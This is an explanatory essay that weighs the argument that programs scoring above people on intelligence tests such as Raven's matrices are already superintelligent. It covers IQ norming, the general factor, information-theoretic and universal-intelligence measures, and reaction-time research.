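# General intelligence as information processing: what intelligence tests measure and whether computers already exceed human scores

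## The argument and its terms

Psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for the ability, if it is a single ability, that makes a person who does well on one kind of mental test likely to do well on others. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) quotes a much-cited definition, "a very general mental capability", which covers reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Intelligence tests estimate this ability by comparing a person's answers with those of a large sample of people. Computer programs can take many of the same tests, which invites the argument that superintelligence, usually discussed as a future possibility, already exists in programs that pursue no goals.

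The argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence is the capacity to process information.
2. Tests such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, a non-verbal test made of patterned grids, measure general intelligence.
3. Some existing computer systems score above people on those tests.
4. Whatever far exceeds people in general intelligence is superintelligent.

Therefore superintelligence exists, in systems that have no agency.

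The conclusion does not strictly need premise 1. The premise is included because psychologists made these tests for people, so there has to be a reason to count a machine's score at all. If general intelligence simply is the capacity to process information, a computer can have it without having goals or a body. In the 1970s, researchers began to report that people with quicker reactions on very simple tasks also had higher test scores. *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) recounts that some of them explained this by a direct analogy with computers, in which everyone runs much the same program and people with faster processors do better at everything that involves thinking. Premise 1 therefore raises a conceptual question (what quantity "information-processing capacity" could name) and an empirical one (whether people with higher scores really do process information faster).

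Premise 2 depends on what Raven's Progressive Matrices measure in people. The evidence for premise 3 is the record of programs written to solve such tests and the scores of current AI models. But a machine's high score supports the argument only if it means what the same score would mean for a person, so doubt about this weakens both premises. Premise 4 depends on whether a system without agency can be superintelligent.

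The argument has two gaps even if its premises are accepted. Under premise 3, machines score above people, but premise 4 requires something that far exceeds them. The conclusion also depends on a further fact, that the high-scoring systems lack agency. This is easy to grant for a program that only solves puzzles, but it has to be checked for anything more elaborate.

Agency here means the capacity to choose actions over time in pursuit of goals, using feedback from the environment. A narrow system performs well on only one kind of task. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level, though definitions differ on whether it must cover nearly all domains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes a related distinction between depth and breadth, which comes from a framework for grading AI systems. Depth is how well a system does a given task, and breadth is how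 many kinds of task it can do. A program that could solve every matrix problem but do nothing else would have great depth and almost no breadth.

### A matrix problem

On a typical problem from Raven's test, as Lovett and Forbus, in *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, describe it, the taker sees a grid of three rows and three columns with the bottom right cell empty, and picks the figure that completes it from eight candidates. Here is an invented problem of that kind, with words in place of drawings:

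| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | one circle | two squares | three triangles |
| Middle row | one square | two triangles | three circles |
| Bottom row | one triangle | two circles | ? |

In both the top and middle rows, the number of marks goes from one to two to three, so the empty cell should hold three marks. Both rows also have circles, squares and triangles, each in one cell, but in a different order. The bottom row already has a triangle and circles, which leaves squares, so the answer is three squares.

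Researchers call a steady change from cell to cell a "quantitative pairwise progression", and they call three different things that recur in every row in varying order a "distribution of three". The wrong answers would probably include three circles, which follows only the count rule, and two squares, which follows only the shape rule. A taker who notices only one of the two rules will therefore find a tempting wrong answer. Someone who guesses blindly among the eight options has a one in eight chance of being right.

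The problem requires no vocabulary or schooling in any particular subject, which is much of the test's appeal. Psychologists use the test to assess fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Lovett and Forbus also built a program that solves such problems by analogy, and it matched the average American adult on the 60-item Standard Progressive Matrices. They published that result in 2017, so something close to premise 3 was already true of a system built for visual puzzles.

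### From answers to an IQ

A test begins as a set of trial questions, which psychologists call items. Developers measure an item's difficulty by the proportion of people who get it right, so "difficult" means difficult for people. Anderson explains that developers then keep only the items that correlate positively with one another, meaning that a person who gets one right is more likely to get the others right. The raw score is the number of correct answers on the remaining items. An item that everybody solves easily does not help distinguish between people and has little place in the test, however hard it might be for a computer.

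A raw score of 52 out of 60 means little without knowing how other people score. Developers therefore give the test to a norm sample under fixed conditions. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015), these usually include a quiet room, instructions read word for word from a script, and the same materials for everyone. Developers of intelligence tests often match the sample to the census on parental education, region and other characteristics. In *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) call the group with which a test taker is compared the "reference population". This is commonly everyone of the same age in the same country. When developers calculate separate norms for each such population and important decisions depend on the scores, the rule of thumb is to test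 at least 400 people from each.

The earliest scale worked differently. Alfred Binet, who devised the first intelligence test, gave each child a mental age, the age at which the child's score would be average. Wilhelm Stern then divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so that a ten-year-old who scored like an average twelve-year-old had an intelligence quotient of 120. The quotient breaks down for adults, because mental age stops rising somewhere between 14 and 18. Modern tests keep the name IQ and drop the division. They use the distance from the average of the reference population:

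IQ = 100 + 15z, where z = (raw score − average raw score) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose that people of the test taker's age solve 40 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A taker who solves 52 is 12 problems, or two standard deviations, above the average, so z = 2 and the IQ is 100 + 15 × 2 = 130. If scores follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about 97.7% of people fall below that point. The score also depends heavily on the comparison group. *The Pair Test* applies the same formula to its memory test separately within five age bands between 8 and 18, so the same performance earns a younger child a higher standard score wherever older children do better on average.

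The 97.7% figure is correct only if the scores follow a bell curve. Developers can convert raw scores with the formula alone, which preserves the shape of the distribution, or they can adjust the spacing between scores so that they form a bell curve. With the second method, the percentages are correct by construction.

An IQ, then, is a rank in a human population. Test publishers sometimes encourage people to read it as an amount, like a weight in kilograms. Pearson, a large publisher, tells users that standard scores lie on an equal-interval scale, so that a gap of a given size represents the same difference in skill anywhere on the scale. Timmerman and colleagues reject this as a general claim. They point out that scores comparing a person with a population give an order, and that changing the formula cannot turn an order into a measurement with equal steps. Showing that the steps are equal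 requires a separate argument, for instance that the scores fit a suitable statistical model of how people answer the items. Timmerman and colleagues have the better case, because stretching scores to fit a bell curve determines how many people fall between IQ 100 and IQ 115, but not how much more ability the person at 115 has. The scale also has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with 70.

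This is a problem for premise 4, because "far exceeds" is a claim about amount. The size of the norm sample also limits how high the scale can go. A sample of 400 will contain about nine people above 130 and almost certainly nobody above 160, a score that roughly one person in 32,000 exceeds on the bell curve. Even if the sample included all eight billion people alive, the highest rank would correspond to an IQ of about 195, and a figure such as 300 would have no meaning as a rank. The raw score doesn't help much either, because a machine that solves all 60 problems ties with every person who solves all 60, and the test cannot show how much better it could have done.

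Norms are also specific to a time and a population. Average scores rose from one generation to the next during the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect, so the same raw score earns a lower IQ against newer norms. Review bodies treat norms as out of date after 8 or 20 years, depending on the body. The Institute of Medicine, referring to people with disabilities, adds that a test can give inaccurate scores for groups that the norm sample did not include. A computer differs from the norm sample much more than any of these people do.

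### The positive manifold and the general factor

People treat a score on grids of shapes as a sign of *general* intelligence because those who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In 1904, Spearman's *General Intelligence* reported correlations among school marks, musical talent and the ability to tell two tones apart in a small group of boys at a preparatory school. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 means they rise together perfectly. All of Spearman's correlations were positive. The last column of the table is a modern calculation from his figures.

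| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – | 0.72 |

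Scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively with one another, a pattern called the positive manifold. John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had denied that there was any general factor. According to Deary and colleagues, he found positive correlations among the tests in all of them. The definition still needs the word "almost", because *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, points to zero and negative correlations among single items in many published data sets.

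The general factor, or g, is the statistical factor that summarises these correlations. Statisticians often extract it by putting all the tests on the same scale and finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people, called the first principal component. A test's loading is its correlation with this sum, and the average of the squared loadings is the share of all the variation that the factor accounts for. In Spearman's table the share is about 68%, which is high, partly because four of the six measures are school subjects. On broad sets of tests it is usually nearer 40%. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to one test, and chance.

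*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports a general factor extracted by a related method from four tests in a very large British sample. The matrix test had a loading of 0.55 on that factor. The square of the loading is the share of variation in matrix scores that the factor accounts for, about 30%, so most of the variation came from something else. Loadings differ between sets of tests, but a score on one test is never quite the same thing as a position on the general factor.

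Critics have long suspected that the statistical method itself creates g. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould held that it necessarily does, which Deary and colleagues call simply incorrect. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi (2007) argued more carefully that if all the correlations in a table are positive, a general factor with positive loadings follows algebraically. He had a computer make up random positive correlations among five imaginary tests and generate scores for 1,000 imaginary people. The factor he extracted described 56% of the variation, although no common cause had gone into the numbers. The method cannot produce positive correlations among tests that have none, so the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among real tests, is a real discovery about people. But Shalizi's example shows that the existence of a general factor does not establish that one thing in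 the head causes it.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is the statistic, from psychological g, which would be a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Whether psychological g exists is disputed, because the same correlations could come from many overlapping processes, or from abilities that strengthen one another as a child develops. Premise 1 is a claim about psychological g, because it says what general intelligence *is*. Psychologists sometimes write as if the matter were settled. For example, *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* describes the first principal component of "any set of reliable tests of information processing" and notes that researchers often interpret it as g. But every mental test involves information processing in some sense, so that description doesn't identify the one capacity the tests share. The factor also comes from differences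 between people. A single test taker, human or machine, can have a position on it, but the correlations that define it exist only across a population.

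## What it could mean to measure intelligence as information processing

Premise 1, that general intelligence is the capacity to process information, can be read as a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that intelligence consists in processing information, whatever the processor is made of. According to *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, this is the prevailing view among AI scientists. It allows a computer to be intelligent, but it allows the same of a pocket calculator and gives no way to tell how intelligent either one is. The argument needs the strong claim, that intelligence is a quantity of information processing, so a system with more of it is more intelligent.

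The quantity being measured might be the number of bits a system handles per second, the number of operations it performs per second, its ability to find short descriptions of data, or its success across many environments. A network router moves vast amounts of data but solves no problems, so any of these measures that gives it a high score must be measuring something other than intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a lookup table that gives intelligent answers by finding them in a stored list, with almost no processing. People disagree about whether such a table would be intelligent, so it is a harder case than the router.

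### Bits per second

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 3 bits pick out one of eight and 10 bits pick out one of 1,024. In general, a choice among N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Predictable messages carry less information. After a "q" in English text, the next letter is nearly always "u", so the "u" adds almost no information. Entropy is the average information per message, allowing for predictability.

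Some psychologists have tried to express intelligence itself in bits. Bionity, an online science encyclopedia, credits Lehrl and Fischer (1990) with a formula for the capacity of short-term memory:

C = Ck × D

Here Ck is a person's processing speed in bits per second, D is the number of seconds for which information stays in short-term memory, and C is the capacity in bits. In an invented example, someone who processes 15 bits per second and retains them for 5 seconds has a capacity of 75 bits. Some researchers have argued that the general factor can be understood as this capacity, which is almost exactly premise 1. The formula gives absurd results for machines. A 64-gigabyte memory stick holds about 500 billion bits, nearly seven billion times the capacity of the person in the example. The formula can only be plausible as a measure of differences between people, whose minds otherwise work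 in much the same way.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how much information people handle in a wide range of tasks and arrived at about 10 bits per second. They consider the different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, that the figure amounts to a choice among roughly 1,000 strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second.

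The limit also appears when people are only taking in information, so slow fingers do not explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it from memory. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A 2018 record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards corresponds to about 18 bits per second. Rates in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is a rough order of magnitude.

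Zheng and Meister compare this with a home wireless network, which people expect to carry 100 million bits per second, ten million times the human figure. Zimmer (2024), reporting on the estimate for The New York Times, put the typical American download rate at about 262 million. A network's rate includes every bit that crosses the link, but the human figure includes only the bits that make a difference to the task. The human figure would be much higher if it were counted the same way as a network's. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cone cells of one human eye, which respond to light, can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, sixteen times the 100 million expected of a home network.

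*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a paper on brain implants, adds that the 10-bit figure leaves out most of what the body does to carry out a decision. Someone who turns one face of a Rubik's cube has to position the fingers, steady the grip and correct the movement by touch, but only the choice of which face to turn counts toward the figure. So whether a person or a home network has more "information-processing capacity" depends on where one measures it.

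Under the throughput reading, the router still counts as intelligent even if we include only information that matters to a task, because a router's task is to deliver every bit unchanged, which makes every bit relevant. Jiang draws this distinction between relevant and total information for brain implants, which can record an enormous volume of neural signals that contain little information about the task. Requiring a system to transform its input instead of copying it would exclude the router, but not a program that converts video from one format to another, which transforms millions of bits per second and is no more intelligent than the router.

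Throughput even ranks human activities in the wrong order. The answer to a matrix problem with eight options carries at most 3 bits, so someone who thinks for a minute before answering produces at most 0.05 bits per second, 1/200 of the rate of a fast typist copying a text. Yet psychologists use matrix problems, not typing, to assess reasoning. The count leaves out the thinking done during that minute. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review of attempts to join the two fields, notes that information theory deals with sets of possible messages, whereas the study of cognition deals with particular ones. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about its arbitrary use in other fields.

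The narrower claim that people who process simple information faster also reason better may still be true. But a correlation between speed and IQ among people would not justify calling a router intelligent just because it processes data quickly.

### Operations per second

Counting operations instead of bits takes into account the work a system does between question and answer. Estimates for the brain vary widely. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on the data needed to limit machines to human abilities, reports an estimate that a computer would need about 10¹⁴ instructions per second to replicate all of a person's functions. This estimate is based on how much computing robots need to find the edges of objects in images. The paper also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who concluded from the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, that the brain uses at most about 10¹⁷ operations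 per second. The largest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, which exceeds both estimates.

The number of operations a computer performs per second describes its hardware, but what the computer can solve depends at least as much on its program. If that number measured intelligence, a supercomputer would be superintelligent whatever program it ran. It can perform as many operations per second when it repeatedly adds one to a number as when it forecasts the weather. A router's chips also perform billions of operations per second.

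Speed is a fair proxy for ability only if everyone runs much the same program, as in Anderson's analogy between people and computers. People and machines run different programs, and a better program often needs fewer operations. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same answer in two operations. A measure that counted operations would give the less efficient method the higher score.

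### Compression and the C-test

Neither count measures whether the processing achieves anything. Algorithmic information theory offers a measure that does. It defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print "0" a trillion times, while for a typical string of random digits, no program is much shorter than the string itself. Finding a program shorter than the data compresses the data, and this requires finding a pattern in them.

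Prediction requires patterns too. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) discusses the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which nearly everyone continues with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Test designers mark 10 as correct because they prefer the simpler of two rules that fit the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter observe that the correct answer in Raven's test is also the one that follows from the simplest pattern. If general intelligence is the ability to infer simple rules from data, premise 2 becomes much easier to defend, because matrix problems plainly require that ability.

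In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado turned this idea into an intelligence test, the C-test. Test takers continue a sequence of letters or fill in a missing letter. Each sequence has a complexity k, which is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the C-test uses a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also takes running time into account. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and the next letter is m, because each step skips two letters. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, so the next letter is g. The designers chose sequences for which one rule is clearly simpler than any other that fits.

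Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, report that the C-test problems ranged from k = 7 to k = 14. Problems below that range looked trivial, and the designers found those above it very challenging. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests. However, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the experimental procedure amateur and note that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. The correlation is therefore only weak evidence that IQ tests measure the ability to compress.

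The C-test could give a meaning to "far exceeds" in premise 4. Unlike the difficulty of an ordinary test item, the complexity of a C-test item is defined mathematically and does not depend on how people perform. Designers could in principle write items with k = 30 or k = 100 and use them to compare machines that are far beyond any person. An IQ cannot do this because it is a rank among people.

However, a small Perl program that a student had written to answer IQ questions also scored slightly above people on the C-test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that their research plan was "hit by a fatal torpedo". They still connected intelligence with inductive inference (working out general rules from examples) but no longer considered such tests adequate for machines. The value k measures how complex a rule is, but complexity indicates how hard the rule is to find only if the solver has to look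 for it. A programmer who expects a certain kind of rule can write it into the program in advance.

One remedy is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models by having them write formulas or programs that generate number sequences of increasing complexity. As the sequences became more complex, the models' formulas became longer and less structured, and some programs just printed the sequence, which compresses nothing. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The scoring method is still useful, because a test taker who must supply a short rule cannot rely on a stored answer.

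The compression reading rightly gives a router no credit, because a router passes data on unchanged and finds no patterns in them. Programs that compress files, such as ZIP, do shorten data, but they look mainly for repetition and would miss the rule that lets a short program generate the digits of π. It seems reasonable for a measure to give them a little credit, since they have a little of the ability to find patterns.

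### Success across environments

Legg and Hutter object to the C-test because the test-taker only observes. In the real world, an intelligent system also has to act, and its actions affect what it observes next. They condensed many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one, which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent in this sense is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time.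 If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

Legg and Hutter turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
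- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
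- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the weighted sum of the rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose that only two environments existed, a simple one with K = 2 and a complex one with K = 5. Their weights would be 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031. A specialist gets the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one, while a generalist gets some reward in both:

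| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.25 × 0 + 0.031 × 1 ≈ 0.031 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.031 × 0.2 ≈ 0.156 |

The generalist scores five times as high, although it is poor at the complex task. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would score very low. It gets a very high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A very basic learner, which only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, would have a higher Υ. The router would also score very low because it does one fixed job.

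A program that solves only matrix problems is in the same position as Deep Blue, so on this reading of premise 1, the high test score in premise 3 is almost no evidence of general intelligence. This reading also weakens the conclusion. A system can reach a high Υ only by choosing actions over time in light of the rewards it receives, which is close to the definition of agency. Someone who measures intelligence this way can therefore hardly claim that a superintelligence without agency exists.

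Nobody knows a person's Υ, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly. Legg and Hutter suspect that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the senses. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, but no real computer could run it.

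The weights are the most disputed part of the formula. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and think people interpret it in enormously different ways. More importantly, they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. In their view, machine-learning researchers' arguments for simple hypotheses are practical ones about reducing computation and predicting new data, and don't show that the world is simple.

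In decision theory, the framework that Dominitz and Manski prefer, a decision maker has to choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees that people should not choose a dominated action, but there is usually no single best choice among the remaining actions, only reasonable ways to choose. Similarly, neither the specialist nor the generalist in the table dominates the other, since each does better in one environment, so their ranking depends entirely on the weights.

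Legg and Hutter acknowledge a related weakness, which is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or, in their terms, on the reference machine. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, but a few bits can change a ranking. If the first environment took 5 bits to describe in another language and the second took 2, the specialist in the example would score 0.25 and the generalist about 0.07. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of reference machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

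The weights can be partly defended. There are infinitely many environments but only finitely many programs of any given length, so the weights must shrink towards zero as programs get longer if they are to add up to a finite total. Some preference for simplicity is therefore unavoidable in the long run, but this requirement doesn't determine how fast the weights should shrink. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes a version in which complex environments matter more than they do for Legg and Hutter. It also restricts the test to environments that respond quickly to the agent's actions, so that a short test can give a usable score.

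Supporters of IQ tests have weaker grounds to object than Dominitz and Manski do. If 10 is the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 on a test, and 58 is wrong, the test rewards a preference for simplicity. So anyone who accepts premise 2 accepts some form of Occam's razor, at least for puzzles. Applying it to every environment an agent might face is a much larger step, which Dominitz and Manski refuse to take.

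### Block's lookup table

Block's 1981 thought experiment was an objection to the Turing test, which a machine passes if human judges cannot distinguish it from a person in a typed conversation. As Legg and Hutter describe it, his machine is just a big table of questions and answers. It appears intelligent but only looks up the right entry. Such a table could not exist in practice. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, a judge typing for ten minutes produces 6,000 bits. The table would need entries for about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with more than 1,800 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

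For a fixed intelligence test, on the other hand, the table would be small, because sixty answers with at most eight options each take up no more than 180 bits. A program that stored the answer key to the Standard Progressive Matrices would score 60 out of 60 without processing any of the figures. A perfect score on a known test is therefore no evidence of reasoning until we have ruled out that the answers were already stored in the machine.

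Block's lookup table scores the same on throughput as a person who answers at the same rate. Operations per second don't distinguish them either, because a fast computer could search the table at full speed. The table might score very low on total operations per answer, as Block would want, but so would every other method that finds an answer in few operations.

A better reason to call the table unintelligent is that it doesn't compress its answers. It lists each one separately and contains no rule that would make the list shorter. The C-test records only answers, so a table could pass it, and an examiner has to look inside the machine to find out whether it compresses them. According to Legg and Hutter, Dowe has proposed extending the Turing test for this reason, so that the machine must also have a compressed representation of the subject.

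Legg and Hutter themselves give the opposite reply. If a lookup table succeeded in a huge range of environments, they would count it as intelligent however it worked. They also leave efficiency out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their position is consistent, but a defender of premise 1 cannot adopt it. If a machine that does almost no processing can be highly intelligent, then intelligence is the capacity to succeed, and processing information is only the usual way of succeeding.

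### Efficiency in acquiring skills

People are reluctant to call the table intelligent largely because they think whoever filled it in did the work, since that person had to know the good answers beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) looks for a definition of intelligence that allows comparisons between two AI systems and between AI systems and people. He argues that the definition cannot be based on skill at a task, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

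Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the data and practice it receives), and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and both learn to solve 90% of a new kind of puzzle, one after 10 examples and the other after a million. The first is more intelligent by this definition, although both would score the same on a final test. A lookup table with fixed entries and a router that only forwards data acquire no skills, so neither has any intelligence in this sense.

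Fast learners also score higher on universal intelligence, because slow learners miss reward while they learn. However, an agent with the right responses built in before its first observation can have as high a Υ as one that works them out quickly. Under Chollet's definition, only what the system adds to its starting knowledge counts.

People inherit some of that starting knowledge through evolution and learn much more in childhood, but nobody knows how many bits it amounts to. To get around this problem, Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, that require only elementary notions such as objects and counting, so that people and machines can start from roughly the same point. Raven's matrices also require little prior knowledge, but they do not control for practice. This matters less for people, because few have worked through thousands of matrix problems before they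 take the test. If developers have trained a program on a million of them, its score shows how well it now solves such problems, but it could still be a very inefficient learner.

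## Whether people with higher test scores process information faster

Solving a matrix problem takes many small steps. The test taker must take in the figures, compare them, and remember the rule for the number of marks while looking for the rule for their shape. Someone who completes each step faster can finish more of them before forgetting the earlier results. According to *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, a paper on speed tests, the psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed that speed in such elementary processes contributes to the general factor. In Anderson's theory, speed limits how complex a procedure a person can carry out. On both accounts, speed would help with every mental test and so produce the positive manifold.

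If people with higher test scores process information faster, they should also be faster at tasks so easy that everyone could get them right given enough time. Psychologists have tested this mainly with reaction times and inspection times.

### Reaction time

In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) measured the reaction times of 2,196 people broadly representative of the population in and around Glasgow. They used a small device with a screen and five buttons. In the simple task, participants rested a finger on one button and pressed it as soon as a zero appeared. In the four-choice task, they rested four fingers on four numbered buttons and pressed the one whose number appeared. Participants also took a ten-minute intelligence test of 65 verbal and numerical problems.

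| Age | Average simple reaction time | Correlation with test score | Average four-choice reaction time | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 290 ms | −0.27 | 539 ms | −0.44 |
| 50 | 318 ms | −0.30 | 623 ms | −0.47 |
| 69 | 354 ms | −0.32 | 729 ms | −0.53 |

People with higher intelligence test scores tend to react faster, so the correlations between scores and reaction times are negative. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. Der and Deary report that the average correlations in that review ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for a choice among eight buttons.

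Measurement error explains only a little of the difference between the two tasks. When people repeated the tasks, their first and second results correlated 0.67 for simple reaction time and 0.92 for four-choice reaction time. Dividing a task's correlation with test scores by the square root of its repeat correlation estimates what the correlation would be if the reaction times contained no error. For the 50-year-olds, this changes the correlation from −0.30 to −0.37 for the simple task and from −0.47 to −0.49 for the four-choice task.

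An early hypothesis came even closer to premise 1. Reaction time grows with the number of choices, roughly as Hick's law describes:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(number of choices)

The logarithm is the number of bits in the choice, so b is the extra time that each bit takes. In Der and Deary's data for 30-year-olds, going from no choice to four choices adds 2 bits and 249 milliseconds. That is about 125 milliseconds per bit, or 8 bits per second, close to Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10. If intelligence were the rate at which people process information, b should predict test scores and a should not. Some early results supported this, but later studies found that average reaction times predict scores better than b does, even though b is the measure closest to bits per second.

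Der and Deary also found that the relation between reaction time and test scores is curved, particularly for simple reaction time. It is steeper among people with low scores and flatter among people with high scores, partly because hardly anyone averages much below 200 milliseconds. Slow reactions indicate a low score more reliably than exceptionally fast ones indicate an exceptional score, so the relation is a poor basis for inferring that something much faster than people would be much more intelligent.

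### Inspection time

A slow reaction may come from slow hand movements. The inspection-time task avoids this problem because test takers don't have to answer quickly. They see two vertical lines of clearly different lengths, joined at the top by a horizontal bar. A fraction of a second later, another pattern, called a mask, covers the lines, and the test takers indicate which line was longer. Inspection time is the shortest exposure at which a person reaches a set accuracy, such as 90%. In *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*, inspection time averaged about 50 milliseconds and had a correlation of −0.34 with scores on an advanced version of Raven's test.

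*How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?* (Eisma and de Winter, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of 92 studies by Grudnik and Kranzler, which found an average correlation of −0.30 between inspection time and IQ. The correlation was −0.51 after correction for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of scores. The corrected figure estimates what researchers would find with perfect measures in the whole population. Inspection time accounts for 9% of the variation in IQ if the uncorrected correlation is squared, and 26% if the corrected one is.

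The correlation with test scores is high for a task as simple as inspection time, and some psychologists concluded that the task measures how quickly the brain takes in information before any conscious thought. Eisma and de Winter give several reasons to doubt this. About half or more of participants report using a visual illusion as a clue, such as the shorter line seeming to grow when the mask appears. People also improve with practice. In one earlier experiment, participants with low IQs looked away from the target about 16 times in 240 trials, while participants with normal IQs never did.

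Their own experiments also suggest that the task measures more than how fast the visual system works, because clearer instructions helped so much. In the first experiment, 27 of 147 engineering students got fewer than 60% of the answers right, when guessing would give 50%. They then gave a new group of 159 students clearer instructions and some practice, and accuracy was substantially higher. Accuracy correlated only 0.18 with a short version of Raven's advanced test, although engineering students probably vary too little in ability to show a strong correlation. Students who blinked while the lines were visible also did worse.

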